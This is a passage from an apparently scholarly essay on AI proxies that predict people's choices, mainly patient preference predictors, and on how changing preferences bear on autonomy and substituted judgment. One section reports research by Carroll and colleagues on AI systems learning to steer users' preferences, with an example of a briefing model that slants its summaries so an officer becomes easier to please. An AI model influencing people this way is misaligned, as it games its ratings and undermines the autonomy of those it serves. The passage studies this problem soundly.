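If Alice never wrote anything about illness, death or religion, the model will still give an answer, based on patterns in the text of millions of other people. This answer is unhelpful because the predictor was personalised in order to use Alice's own values. It is also misleading because her family can't tell it from an answer based on something she said.

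Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. Alice spent most of her life in a church that forbids withdrawing life support, and she often repeated its teaching. Lately she has told a friend that she has doubts, but she still repeats the teaching to her family because she fears their judgment. A fine-tuned model will tend to reproduce the view that appears most often, so it will probably predict that she wants life support. Giving personal messages extra weight wouldn't correct this, because they contain both views.

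Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a search tool. The family asks a question, and the tool returns verbatim passages from Alice's writing, with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment. The passages may expose an affair or a friend's secrets, and the family may end up with three messages on each side and no answer. Marchegiani regards the lack of an answer as a strength, because the family can see that the evidence conflicts.

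The argument works well against a model that gives only a verdict, but it is less convincing as a dilemma, because a record can contain evidence that no single passage states. Suppose Alice had answered ten questions like those in the GPT-4 tests, trading longer survival against health limitations. Together, her answers might give a good idea of how she would answer an eleventh, although none of them mentions it. Marchegiani could reply that the answers are relevant evidence and that the family should see them. They should, but they would still have to combine the answers themselves. Dawes found that people are good at identifying relevant information but bad at combining it, and surrogates' results in the tests give no reason to think that relatives are an exception.

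A model can read the relevant passages, with their dates, in its prompt instead of absorbing them through fine-tuning, so people can see the evidence it was given. Earp and colleagues imagine a model that cites a 1990 email to support its prediction. In the email, a man called John said he would never want to live the way a friend's father did after a stroke. The family could check that the email exists and decide how much a remark from 1990 should count, but they couldn't be sure that it produced the prediction. Researchers could test whether the passages or the prediction helps surrogates more by giving some surrogates the passages, others the prediction and others both. They would then check the surrogates' predictions against the answers of patients who can still speak for themselves.

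### What posts and emails leave out

All of these tools need a record that is relevant to medicine. Several critics doubt that a person's digital footprint (their posts, messages, purchases and searches) is such a record. People write posts for an audience and often show only the life they want others to see. They may express religious or political views to avoid criticism, as Alice did with her family. They also convey a lot through tone, gesture and expression, which text doesn't preserve.

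Earp and colleagues reply that some people express themselves more honestly online than in person. In one study they cite, people who felt more able to show their "true self" online also posted more often, and more personally, on Facebook. A model might therefore be able to tell whose posts to trust. But this doesn't show that the posts reveal treatment preferences, since someone can write honestly about a divorce and never mention breathing machines. Di Cursi and colleagues found that Facebook posts didn't consistently help language models with a personality test, which seems easier than predicting treatment preferences.

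They reply more convincingly that people also try to make a good impression when discussing future care with a doctor, for example by stressing family and faith over their own freedom, so the problem isn't specific to social media. A predictor also doesn't need social media. Earp and colleagues would rather use health records, interviews and questionnaires, or a set of choices between treatments that patients could complete in a waiting room. These sources are much closer to the decision. But a patient who can answer such questions could also write down instructions, and another critic, Mertes, argues that collecting enough data for a good predictor may take more effort than helping people write instructions.

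### Patients who have never decided

Adults such as S and Alice once had a settled way of deciding, even if the record of it is poor, but young children have never had one. Wilkinson and colleagues ask whether a predictor could work for children by estimating what they will want when they are older.

The paper's main example is based on a British case from 2008. Hannah, aged 12, has had leukaemia, and the treatment damaged her heart. Her doctors recommend a transplant and think she will probably die within months without one. She refuses and says she won't change her mind.

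Some people who spoke to Hannah thought she was mature enough to decide. If she was, and if she has the same rights as an adult, a forecast of regret could inform her but would not entitle anyone to overrule her. Wilkinson and colleagues think the case for prediction is strongest for children who can't yet decide but will be able to one day. Even for them, the forecast would have to predict what a future adult will think, and because a baby has no writings or past choices, it would have to be based almost entirely on other people. Some children will never gain capacity, so no later judgment could confirm a prediction about them. Wilkinson and colleagues think doctors should keep to these children's best interests.

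Decisions made for children also show how a choice can create the preference that seems to justify it. Suppose most children grow up glad of what their parents decided about a certain operation, whether or not they had it. A predictor could then correctly forecast the child's later approval of either option, but this wouldn't help the parents choose. The same problem can arise if people tend to regret whatever was done.

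Wilkinson and colleagues therefore conclude that a child's predicted future preferences can't support substituted judgment the way an adult's past preferences can, though they may help show what is in the child's interests. The real Hannah later accepted a transplant, and at 18 she was glad she had. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that being allowed to refuse may have given her room to change her mind, and that she might have kept opposing the operation if doctors had forced it on her.

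## How preferences change, and which self a proxy should answer to

Adults change their minds too, though few as quickly as Hannah did. If the foundation officer's 500 decisions cover ten years, they combine the judgments of a nervous newcomer with those of a veteran, and a model trained on all of them may match neither. People who write instructions for their future medical care take a bigger risk, since their doctors may not need the instructions until decades later. Researchers can measure how fast a record goes out of date. Those measurements can inform the ethical question of whether a proxy should follow the earlier or the later person, but they can't answer it.

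### How much people expect to change

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson found in *The End of History Illusion* (2013) that people expect to change less in the future than they remember changing in the past. They recruited most of their 19,000 participants, aged 18 to 68, through the website of a French television programme. In the first study, 7,519 people completed a short personality questionnaire, then completed it again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared the predictions of 30-year-olds, for example, with the memories of 40-year-olds, so that both groups described the same decade of life. The younger group predicted less change than the older group remembered, and this held throughout adult life. The researchers found the same pattern when 2,717 people rated the importance of values such as success and security, and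 when 7,130 people named their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and kind of holiday.

In a smaller experiment with 170 people, some said what they would pay today to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said what they would pay to see their favourite band of ten years ago perform next week. The first group's average was $129 and the second's was $80.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that nobody followed the participants over time to see how much they changed, so the older groups may have exaggerated how much they had changed in the past. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to rule this out with a separate survey that had measured 3,808 Americans' personalities twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the two measurements agreed at 0.52. The figure for the French participants was almost the same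 (0.51) when based on their memories, but 0.65 when based on their predictions. This supports the claim that the predictions were wrong, although the two surveys used different questionnaires in different countries. Jarrett also doubts the concert comparison, because fans of an old favourite may have disliked its later albums or seen it many times since.

The science writer Berreby reports another objection, from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Someone can predict no change in each preference and still expect to change overall. Suppose each of your five favourites has a 30 per cent chance of changing within ten years. The best prediction for each is that it will stay the same, but the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Quoidbach and colleagues partly answer this with a follow-up in which 1,163 people estimated only how much they had changed, or would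 change, "as a person". Participants still predicted less change than they remembered, though the question is so vague that it is hard to say what a correct answer would be.

A long-running American survey gives a more direct test, because it asked people to predict their life satisfaction in ten years and then measured it about nine years later. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, conclude from it that people underestimate how much they will change. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, draw a different conclusion from the same survey. On a scale from 0 to 10, people predicted that their satisfaction would move by an average of 0.82 points, up or down, and it moved by 0.97. But only 36 per cent predicted too little change, while 38 per cent were right and 26 per cent predicted too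 much. The illusion therefore describes the average better than it describes most individuals, and life satisfaction is not itself a preference. The illusion may also depend on culture. In the four studies reported in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected less change than they recalled, but Chinese participants expected about as much as they recalled.

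*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) compared public beliefs with data on 166,971 people from eight long-term surveys. Americans rated personality traits as changing less over a lifetime than almost anything else on a list that included health, income and self-esteem. In the surveys, average personality changed about as much as most of the other things on the list. The importance people placed on religion, which is closer to a value than a trait, changed least of the 32 things measured. But these are averages for each age, and as Quoidbach and colleagues point out, an average can stay level while individuals move in opposite directions.

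Together, these studies suggest that someone who appoints a proxy for the next ten years will probably underestimate, perhaps only slightly, how far their preferences will drift from the proxy's by the end.

### How long treatment preferences last

Medical researchers have asked the same people more than once which treatments they would want near the end of life. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70 per cent of preferences were stable. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies covering 5,711 patients and found less stability. In ten of those studies, at least half of the patients changed their preferences or their broader goals.

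Part of the difference comes from how the reviewers counted. Murali and colleagues treat patients as unstable if they change their answer at least once, so patients who answer more often have more chances to count as unstable. Suppose patients choose between two options and have a 90 per cent chance of giving their usual answer each time, independent of their earlier answers. If researchers ask them twice, 18 per cent will give different answers. If researchers ask them seven times, 52 per cent will change at least once (1 − 0.9⁷), even though nobody's settled preference has changed.

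The better studies in the review fit this explanation. The share of patients who changed their preferences rose by about 7 percentage points with each additional round of questions, but the length of the study made no difference. If preferences mostly drifted steadily in one direction, there should have been more change in longer studies. Fifteen studies are too few to rule out drift, but much of the change may be the same back-and-forth that appears within weeks in the kidney experiments.

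Illness can change preferences more systematically. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports interviews with frail older people after an acute illness and again 12 and 24 weeks later. The share who considered it important to extend their lives fell from 43 per cent to 32, then rose to 39. Only 61 per cent gave this aim the same importance throughout, compared with at least 80 per cent for aims such as comfort and independence. Psychologists have found a similar "hospitalization dip", in which people want less life-sustaining treatment soon after a hospital stay than they did before it, but most of the difference has disappeared several months later. A model trained on data from the weeks after a hospital stay could therefore be a poor guide to the following year, even though its data would be the most recent.

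*Current negative mood encourages changes in end-of-life treatment decisions* describes an experiment in which researchers put people in a good or bad mood, asked which treatments they would want, and repeated the procedure four weeks later. People in a bad mood at the second session changed more of their decisions than those in a good mood.

*Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018) followed 5,726 Dutch people with written directives for six years. Every 18 months, participants reported whether anything important had happened, such as an illness or a death in the family, and whether it had changed their preferences. About 97 per cent of those who had been through such an event said their preferences were the same or stronger.

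But people often don't notice that they have changed. Peter Ditto and Elizabeth Loftus asked 401 people over 65 which life-sustaining treatments they would want, and asked again a year later. The Los Angeles Times reports in *Study questions accuracy of our memory, living wills* that about a third changed their minds, and that most of these people thought their wishes hadn't changed. Van Wijmen and colleagues asked people whether their preferences were stable instead of comparing their answers over time, so their figure for stability may be too high. Their participants had also signed a directive, and may have had firmer views than most people.

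This evidence doesn't support a general expiry date for records. A five-year-old record may be accurate if little has happened to the person, and a five-month-old one may be useless after a serious diagnosis. (Auriemma and colleagues found no consistent link between changes in health and changes in preferences, so even a diagnosis is only a reason to check.)

A foundation can estimate the drift in the officer's decisions directly. Suppose again that the officer can only grant or refuse, and departs from the usual answer one time in ten. The officer will then agree with a month-old decision 82 per cent of the time. If the officer agrees with three-year-old decisions only 74 per cent of the time, some of the usual answers must have changed. Let d be the share that has changed. For those applications, the old and new decisions will match only 18 per cent of the time, when one of them happens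 to be a lapse:

0.82 × (1 − d) + 0.18 × d = 0.74

This gives d = 0.125, so about one in eight of the officer's usual answers has changed in three years. The foundation can then look for the kinds of application where the answers changed and give older decisions on those less weight.

### Whether an earlier self can bind a later one

Some people foresee a change in themselves and try to keep it from having any effect. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse, even if he later asks her to agree. He tells her that his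 ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist.

Suppose the nobleman does change his mind. His wife may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he is no longer there to do it. Parfit thinks this attitude makes sense, because the psychological connections between someone's earlier and later life can become so weak that it is natural to speak of different selves.

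The case is persuasive partly because most readers sympathise with the young man's plan. Suppose instead that he had planned to evict the peasants, made his wife promise to hold him to it, and later relented. His earlier commitment is just as strong and the change in him just as large, but few people would want his wife to insist on the evictions. Our verdict in the original case therefore depends at least partly on what we think of his ideals. A model trained on the young man's letters would correctly predict in both cases that he would have refused his older self's request. His wife could also ask the older man for his reasons and judge whether he has become greedy or has learned something about the estates, which the model couldn't do from those letters alone.

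In medicine, the later self may be unable to give reasons. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses such a case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Margo has Alzheimer's, but a visiting medical student finds her remarkably happy. She enjoys reading mysteries, though she seems to jump around in the book at random, and she paints much the same picture every day. Dworkin supposes that years earlier, while fully competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she might get after developing Alzheimer's. If she now catches pneumonia, should doctors give her antibiotics?

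Dworkin thinks they should follow the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, in living the kind of life one considers good. Margo still has experiential interests, and antibiotics would serve them. But only the competent Margo could judge what would make her life as a whole go well, and she decided that it should not end with years of dementia. For Dworkin, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Margo can no longer do this, so her earlier decision stands.

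The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people care less than Dworkin supposes about the overall shape of their lives. People also sign directives without knowing much about what dementia will be like for them. A competent cancer patient can revise an earlier refusal after finding that treatment is bearable, but Margo can't. Dresser concludes that doctors should give much more weight to whether the patient is enjoying life or suffering now.

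The studies of treatment preferences support Dresser's point about revision, since many patients change their answers when they can. They don't show what Margo would have said if she had understood her later life in advance. Dworkin can also point out that Margo, unlike the nobleman, hasn't changed her mind about the document but has lost the ability to have an opinion on it. That makes it easier to treat the document as her last word, but harder to tell her that she is bound by a choice she can no longer understand. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska adds that many people with less advanced dementia can still value things, even if they can't see their lives as a whole or work out how to get what they value. Their present wishes deserve more weight than Dworkin's two kinds of interest might suggest.

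A perfect patient preference predictor could show the doctors with certainty that the competent Margo would have refused the antibiotics, but that would not settle the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser. They already agree that she would have refused, and disagree about whether that is decisive.

### Choices that change the chooser

Some decisions change what a person values. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change their core preferences. Paul's main real example is becoming a parent, and an imaginary one is becoming a vampire. Your friends who have become vampires may all say that they love it, but they are judging with the preferences they have as vampires.

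Paul argues that people can't make such choices in the usual way, by imagining how each option would be for them and picking the better one, because they can't imagine the new experience well enough. Surveys of parents don't solve the problem, since an average doesn't show how a particular person would find parenthood. Paul suggests that people instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. Critics reply that people can know many important features of such choices in advance, including duties to others and effects on a career. These features do give people plenty to deliberate about, but knowing them doesn't settle whether to weigh them by present or future values.

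Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, explains why some obvious answers fail. Someone who is deciding whether to adopt a child might ask which set of values they would prefer to have. But this higher-order preference may change along with the others, so that the person now prefers to be someone who values a child-free life, and would later prefer to be someone who values parenthood. Pettigrew's own proposal is to treat a person as a group of successive selves. Whichever self has to decide should use a weighted average of how the past, present and future selves value each outcome:

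value of an outcome = (past weight × past value) + (present weight × present value) + (future weight × future value)

The table gives made-up values for the adoption case. The future self in the middle column is the parent this person would become, and the one in the last column is who they would become without a child.

| Self | Value of life as a parent | Value of a child-free life |
|---|---|---|
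| Past | 3 | 6 |
| Present | 4 | 7 |
| Future | 10 | 6 |

With weights of 0.2 for the past self, 0.5 for the present and 0.3 for the future, parenthood is worth 0.6 + 2.0 + 3.0 = 5.6 and a child-free life 1.2 + 3.5 + 1.8 = 6.5, so the person should not adopt. Changing the weights to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 raises the value of parenthood to 7.5 and lowers that of a child-free life to 6.3, so they should adopt.

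The choice of weights can therefore determine the decision. Pettigrew says in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) that future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them, and that past selves deserve some if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. These are reasons not to ignore such selves, but Pettigrew accepts that they don't fix exact weights. An adult deciding for themselves can live with that freedom, but it is more worrying in a proxy because whoever sets the weights may be making the decision.

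The values also have to be on a common scale. If we double the future self's numbers and keep the first set of weights, parenthood is worth 8.6 and a child-free life 8.3, which changes the answer. The doubling doesn't affect that self's own choices, so we can't tell from a record of choices which scale is correct. This is the old problem of comparing two people's happiness, applied to two selves of one person.

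Another difficulty is that the future self exists only because of the choice. Pettigrew mentions recruits who dislike conformity but join the police, knowing that police officers tend to become more conformist. If the officer they would become values the job highly enough, the weighted average may favor joining. By the same reasoning, it could favor taking a pill that would make someone adore a job they now rightly consider pointless. Giving the future self less weight reduces this problem, but it also gives less weight to the parent someone would become by having a child.

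### What caused the change

These examples suggest that a proxy needs to account for why someone's preferences changed as well as when. Suppose the officer funded ambitious projects for years but has rejected every ambitious proposal since January. The table lists five possible explanations.

| Cause | What happened | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The officer read reliable figures showing that most ambitious projects had failed | Whether better results would lead the officer to fund such projects again |
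| Maturing | The officer gradually came to care more about dependable help than about novelty | The officer's own reasons, and similar changes elsewhere in life |
| Adapting to hardship | The board vetoed every ambitious project until the officer stopped wanting them | What the officer chooses after some time without vetoes |
| Manipulation | The office software hid the successful projects | What the software left out, and how the officer reacts on finding out |
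| Fluctuation | The officer had a gloomy few months | Whether the refusals stop without any new reason |

The decisions so far are the same in all five cases, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart. Later decisions would help distinguish some of them. A fluctuation should eventually reverse. An officer who has learned that ambitious projects fail should respond to news that they have started to succeed, but one who has come to value dependability for its own sake might not.

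Learning and manipulation are much harder to tell apart, because both officers sincerely believe that ambitious projects fail, and both would respond to new figures in the same way. They differ in the information they received. Even a complete record of the manipulated officer's choices or thoughts would not show that the software had hidden the successes.

Some influences are less clear-cut than hidden figures. *Default options in advance directives influence how patients set goals* reports an experiment on 132 seriously ill patients. Some received a form with comfort-oriented care already ticked, and 77 per cent of them kept that choice. With a blank form, 61 per cent chose comfort. When life-extending care was already ticked, 43 per cent switched to comfort. Nobody deceived these patients, and they could choose either option, but a model trained on answers to one of the forms would credit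 the patient with a preference that came partly from the form's designer.

A different problem arises when people adapt to hardship by no longer wanting what they can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster compares this to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If someone has stopped wanting an education because nobody would let them have one, their contentment is a poor reason to keep them out of school. Alice, the woman in Marchegiani's example, is harder to judge. Before her crash, she could think of nothing worse than paralysis. If she survived and came to enjoy her life, she might have lowered her standards because she had no alternative, or discovered that she had been wrong about paralysis. She would probably have done some of both. Discounting every adapted preference would mean dismissing what disabled people say about their own lives, but accepting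 them all would justify depriving people of anything they had learned to live without.

A person's sincere approval afterwards is not enough to show that an influence was legitimate rather than manipulative. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler propose a test based on such approval for nudges, which are ways of influencing a choice without removing any options. A nudge passes if the people it influenced are happy with it once they know how it worked. Pettigrew describes a case from Paul and Sunstein that causes trouble for the test. A government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get someone to adopt a child. The new parent comes to love the child and is glad on learning what the government did. The approval is sincere, but the government's methods still seem incompatible with autonomy.

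### When the proxy changes the person

A proxy can cause such changes. Stuart Armstrong gives an example in *Humans are not agents*. Someone doesn't want to live beyond 100, but every year they want to live until the next. The assistant that manages their diary has to arrange a meeting with one of two philosophers. One argues that people should follow their long-term preferences, and the other favours short-term ones. Whichever philosopher the person meets first will permanently convince them.

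If the assistant's only instruction is to satisfy the person's preferences, it has no way to choose between the meetings, because either one will produce a preference it can then satisfy. Real assistants usually have better options, such as arranging both meetings and telling the person about the conflict. But they still have to decide what people see first, and a person who hasn't yet formed a view may be easy to influence.

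Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual model of decisions over time contains situations, actions, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and a fixed reward function. They add a variable, θ, for the person's current preferences. The same events may score differently under different values of θ, and an AI system's actions can change θ as well as the situation.

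Suppose the officer's model writes briefings on ambitious projects. The officer can score the resulting grants by either their original or their later preferences.

| What the model does | Score by original preferences | Score by later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Writes balanced briefings, and the officer's preferences stay the same | 6 | 6 |
| Stresses failures until the officer wants only safe projects | 2 | 9 |

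If the foundation trains the model to get high ratings based on the officer's preferences at the time of rating, the model may learn to stress failures, even if nobody intends this. Stressing failures could lead the officer to want only safe projects, which would make the officer easier to please. Carroll and colleagues show that methods which wrongly assume fixed preferences can reward an AI system for this kind of influence.

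Scoring everything by the officer's original preferences would remove the incentive, but it would also penalize the model for passing on the colleague's point about audits. The new policy would score low by the officer's original preferences and high by the reconsidered ones, so an honest argument and a slanted briefing can receive the same scores.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for a system that can influence preferences. It could follow the person's initial preferences, their final ones, the ones they have at each moment, or the ones they would have had without the system. It could also take only actions that every version of the person would prefer to inaction. They find that each of the eight goals either allows some undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. A system that considers only the immediate effects of its actions has less incentive to steer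 people, because the benefits of steering often come later. But it may still change their preferences by accident, and it can't plan for what they want in the long run.

### Freeze, update, forecast or ask

The designers of a proxy have four main ways to deal with change. One is to freeze the model as it was when the person approved it. This protects the person from other people's manipulation and from the proxy's own influence, and it suits someone who, like the nobleman, wants protection from a later self. But it also preserves their old mistakes. A model frozen before the conversation about audits would go on halving the grants of careful groups in poor districts. Pettigrew makes a similar objection to resolute choice, the theory that people should always stick to the plan that seemed best when they made it. He argues that the theory gives "the dead hand of the past" too much control,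 since someone who had once planned their whole life could never act on a new preference.

Updating the model with each new decision respects the person who has to live with the results, and it captures what they have learned. But it also captures the effects of low moods, slanted briefings and the model itself. The latest preference may be less informed than the one before it. In one study in Murali and colleagues' review, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. The designers could wait until a change had lasted several months before updating the model, which would filter out something like the hospitalization dip, but a dying patient may not live that long.

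A forecast of later preferences is most useful for choices whose effects last decades. If most people who become paralysed eventually find their lives worthwhile, someone about to refuse life-saving treatment for fear of paralysis should hear about it. Acting on the forecast without asking them is much harder to defend. They haven't yet had the experiences or accepted the reasons that would change their mind, and perhaps they never will. Pettigrew quotes the playwright Alan Bennett on the "dreary safari" from left to right that some people make as they age. Even if a model could predict this shift for a young socialist, that would not justify using it to vote conservative on their behalf.

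Returning a decision to the person, which is called deferral, lets them consider new evidence and object to the model's account of them. But it takes up the time the proxy was supposed to save, and the answer may depend on the person's mood or on which option is preselected on the form. The officer can at least answer again next month. It is too late to ask Margo, but when she signed the document, a doctor could have asked her whether it should still apply if she later seemed happy. Her answer would have made her wishes clear, though Dresser would still deny that it settles how doctors should treat her now.

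## Why a correct prediction is not yet the person's decision

Returning a decision to the officer can matter even when the model correctly predicts the officer's answer. Suppose the model predicts a half grant for the repair workshop, and the officer would also have given half after reading the file carefully. If the foundation pays the workshop without showing the officer the file, the workshop gets the same money. But the officer hasn't thought about the application, committed to anything or agreed to the payment, and may be unable to answer for it. How much each of these omissions matters depends on the kind of decision.

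### Predicting a decision and making one

In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004), the philosopher Richard Moran distinguishes two kinds of question that people can ask about their own minds. A theoretical question, such as "What was I about to do?", is about a state of mind that already exists, and the person answers it by discovering that state. A deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", calls for a decision. The officer's question "Will I fund the workshop?" can be either. The officer's past decisions and the model's output are good evidence if the question is theoretical, but if it is deliberative, the officer should look at the workshop's budget and the needs of its district.

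People usually answer questions about their own beliefs by looking at the world. If someone asks whether you think it will rain, you consider the weather, not your past remarks about it. An officer who consults the model to find out their own decision is examining themselves instead of the workshop. Even if the prediction is certain, the fact that the officer would have given half is not a reason to give the workshop half.

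The model's prediction can be indirect evidence about the workshop, but only if the officer's judgment is good. If an officer who judges well would have refused the application, there is probably something wrong with it. People often rely on a trusted colleague's verdict in this way. But the model's accuracy doesn't show that the officer judges well, because a model could predict a biased officer's decisions perfectly and still be a poor guide to which groups deserve money.

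Predictions about oneself can still help a person decide. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. If the gambler looks only at his history, he may use the forecast that he will gamble again as an excuse, but if he ignores it, he may walk into a casino with a full wallet. He would do better to take the forecast seriously and leave his money at home. An officer who learns that they are harsher on Fridays can likewise save difficult files for Monday. In Moran's *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, two critics ask what is supposed to be wrong with taking a spectator's view of oneself. Nothing is wrong with it here, because the gambler and the officer still make up their own minds.

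Some philosophers make a stronger claim, that people can't rationally assign probabilities to their own options while deliberating. Alan Hájek rejects the main arguments for this in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), while Vavova replies that a real puzzle remains. The difference between predicting and deciding doesn't depend on who is right. An officer can be 95 per cent sure that they will award a half grant and still have to read the file.

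Telling the officer the prediction could also change what the officer decides. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that nobody can always predict a free agent's choice, even with full information about the agent and the situation, and even if the choice isn't random. One possible reason is that people react to predictions. The table shows how three officers might react.

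| Officer | Told "you will grant" | Told "you will refuse" | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | grants | grants | only "grant" |
| Suggestible | grants | refuses | both |
| Contrary | refuses | grants | neither |

If an officer always does the opposite of what a model predicts, every prediction shown to her will be wrong, though one hidden from her could be correct. If an officer always does what the model predicts, every prediction shown to her will be correct. A perfect record of predictions shown to an officer therefore doesn't establish what she would have decided without them, because the predictions may have caused her decisions. A foundation could test for this by hiding the prediction for a random half of the files and checking whether the officer's decisions match the predictions less often on those.

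Moran's distinction matters most when someone is still making up their mind. It matters less for routine applications if the officer settled the question earlier by adopting a policy. It also doesn't count against relatives who predict what an unconscious patient would choose, because they aren't using the prediction to avoid making up their minds about their own lives.

### When neither option is better

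According to the philosopher Ruth Chang, some choices have no right answer to predict. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, explains this using a choice between working as a musician and as an accountant. Music offers more artistic pleasure and accounting more financial security, and you may conclude that neither job is better overall. But they aren't equally good either. Suppose the accounting job paid $500 a year more. If the two original jobs were equally good, the extra money would make accounting the better choice:

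if accounting = music, and accounting + $500 > accounting, then accounting + $500 > music

Many people would still find neither job better, so the original jobs can't have been equal. Chang says such options are on a par. A person can commit to one of them, for example by deciding to be someone who puts music first, and this commitment gives them a new reason to choose it. They can also drift, which means taking one option without endorsing anything about it.

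If Chang is right, there was no fact about which job was better for this person before they committed to one. There could still be a fact about which one they would commit to, and a perfect model would predict it. Suppose the officer is torn between a choir and the workshop, and would have committed to the workshop after deciding that practical help should come first. If the foundation pays the workshop because the model predicts this, the officer never makes that commitment. The reason it would have created for favouring the workshop doesn't exist, and the officer can't draw on it when a similar choice comes up next month.

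This argument depends on the controversial claim that options can be on a par. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) lists three other explanations of hard choices: we may lack relevant information, "better" may be a vague word, or the values may be impossible to compare. If we only lack information, one job was better all along, and a model with more information might identify it. The $500 test doesn't rule this out, since someone who can't tell which job is better will usually still be unsure after a small pay rise.

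People's choices don't show how they arrived at them, either. Villiger points out that someone who commits to tennis over football will keep choosing tennis, just like someone who always preferred it. Someone who drifts may choose football next time, just like someone who is indifferent. Some of the changed answers in the kidney experiments may have come from drifting, but the answers alone can't show whether they did.

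Villiger also considers what an AI system that drew only correct conclusions from the available data could add to such choices. Someone who wants to drift can use it like a coin toss. Someone who wants to commit may think of a new reason while talking with it, or find one in its text and adopt it. For example, a person torn between medicine and philosophy might read about pursuing truth regardless of its usefulness, and decide they want to be the kind of person who does that.

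Villiger accepts that the AI system is the author of the decision when people simply do what it tells them, but argues that a reason in its text becomes a person's own once they recognise and endorse it. We think of a friend's advice similarly. But the choice-blindness experiments suggest that people are bad at telling which reasons are theirs. Still acting on the reason months later, when following it had become inconvenient, would be better evidence of a commitment than endorsing it now.

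Kozlovski goes further and argues that people who delegate hard choices to AI give up the power to shape who they are. On this view, whether we may delegate a choice depends on whether it has a right answer, not on the size of the stakes, since we already let AI systems trade stocks and drive cars. This seems too strict for small choices. Someone who lets an assistant pick between tennis and football has lost little, and Chang's own account allows people to drift. The argument is much more convincing for choices that set a direction for years, such as a career or a foundation's priorities. Even then, the officer could commit in advance to favouring the poorer district whenever two applicants are on a par. A model that followed this rule would be carrying out a commitment the officer had made.

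### Whether the right treatment is enough

Supporters of patient preference predictors often argue that using them respects patients' autonomy by helping patients get the treatment they would have chosen. In *It is not about autonomy*, Annoni (2024) objects that respecting someone's autonomy is different from satisfying their preferences. As Marchegiani summarises the argument, autonomy also involves taking part in the decision.

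Annoni supports this with a case about a patient who can still decide, described in Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues' reply, *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (2025). A doctor gives the patient a placebo without telling them, reasonably assuming they would prefer this. If matching a person's preferences were enough to respect their autonomy, this deception would respect the patient's autonomy.

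Earp and colleagues answer that the doctor's deception undermines a choice the patient could have made. An incapacitated patient can't choose, so doctors have to rely on the patient's earlier instructions and values. Earp and colleagues regard respect for autonomy as a matter of degree. If it always required explicit consent at the time, they argue, doctors would fail to respect autonomy when they followed advance directives, renewed prescriptions, treated unconscious patients in emergencies, or used stored tissue for research with only the donor's general consent.

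This is a good reply to the demand for consent at the time of treatment, because the examples show that consent can be general and can come long before. But they don't show that a correct prediction can replace consent. In most of them, the patient did something earlier, such as signing a form or accepting the first prescription. The exception is emergency treatment, which doctors can justify by the patient's interests.

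Funer and Hempeler distinguish predictions from decisions by quoting Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient makes a decision by signing a directive, much as a person makes a promise by saying "I promise". If a model correctly predicts that you would promise to lend me your car, that doesn't oblige you to lend it. Funer and Hempeler also argue that directives are better evidence of what patients want than predictions are. That advantage would disappear if the predictions were always right, but a directive would still be the patient's own act.

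None of this gives the family of S, the young woman in a persistent vegetative state, a better option if she left no instructions. Considering what she would have wanted still seems more respectful than ignoring it. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty, where patients inform themselves, weigh the options and decide, from autonomy as authenticity, where decisions fit the patient's preferences. Prediction can't provide sovereignty, but neither can a human surrogate, so the objection applies to S's husband as much as to a model. An accurate model can help with authenticity.

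Annoni's *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024) suggests justifying predictors in other ways, such as honouring a patient's identity and easing the burden on relatives. Earp and colleagues accept both aims but still think a predictor can respect the autonomy a patient once had. They also agree that predictions shouldn't override patients who can still decide. According to Villiger, however, the philosopher Schwan thinks a predictor might help justify overruling a capable patient whose decision conflicts with their deeper commitments.

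In their 2026 reply to critics, Earp and colleagues agree with Schwan that a predictor should follow the patient's deeper values. For example, they think it should recommend an intravenous drug for a patient who would have refused it only because of a morbid fear of needles. This may well be good for the patient. But such a model is designed to differ sometimes from what the patient would have decided, so its output is even harder to describe as the patient's decision.

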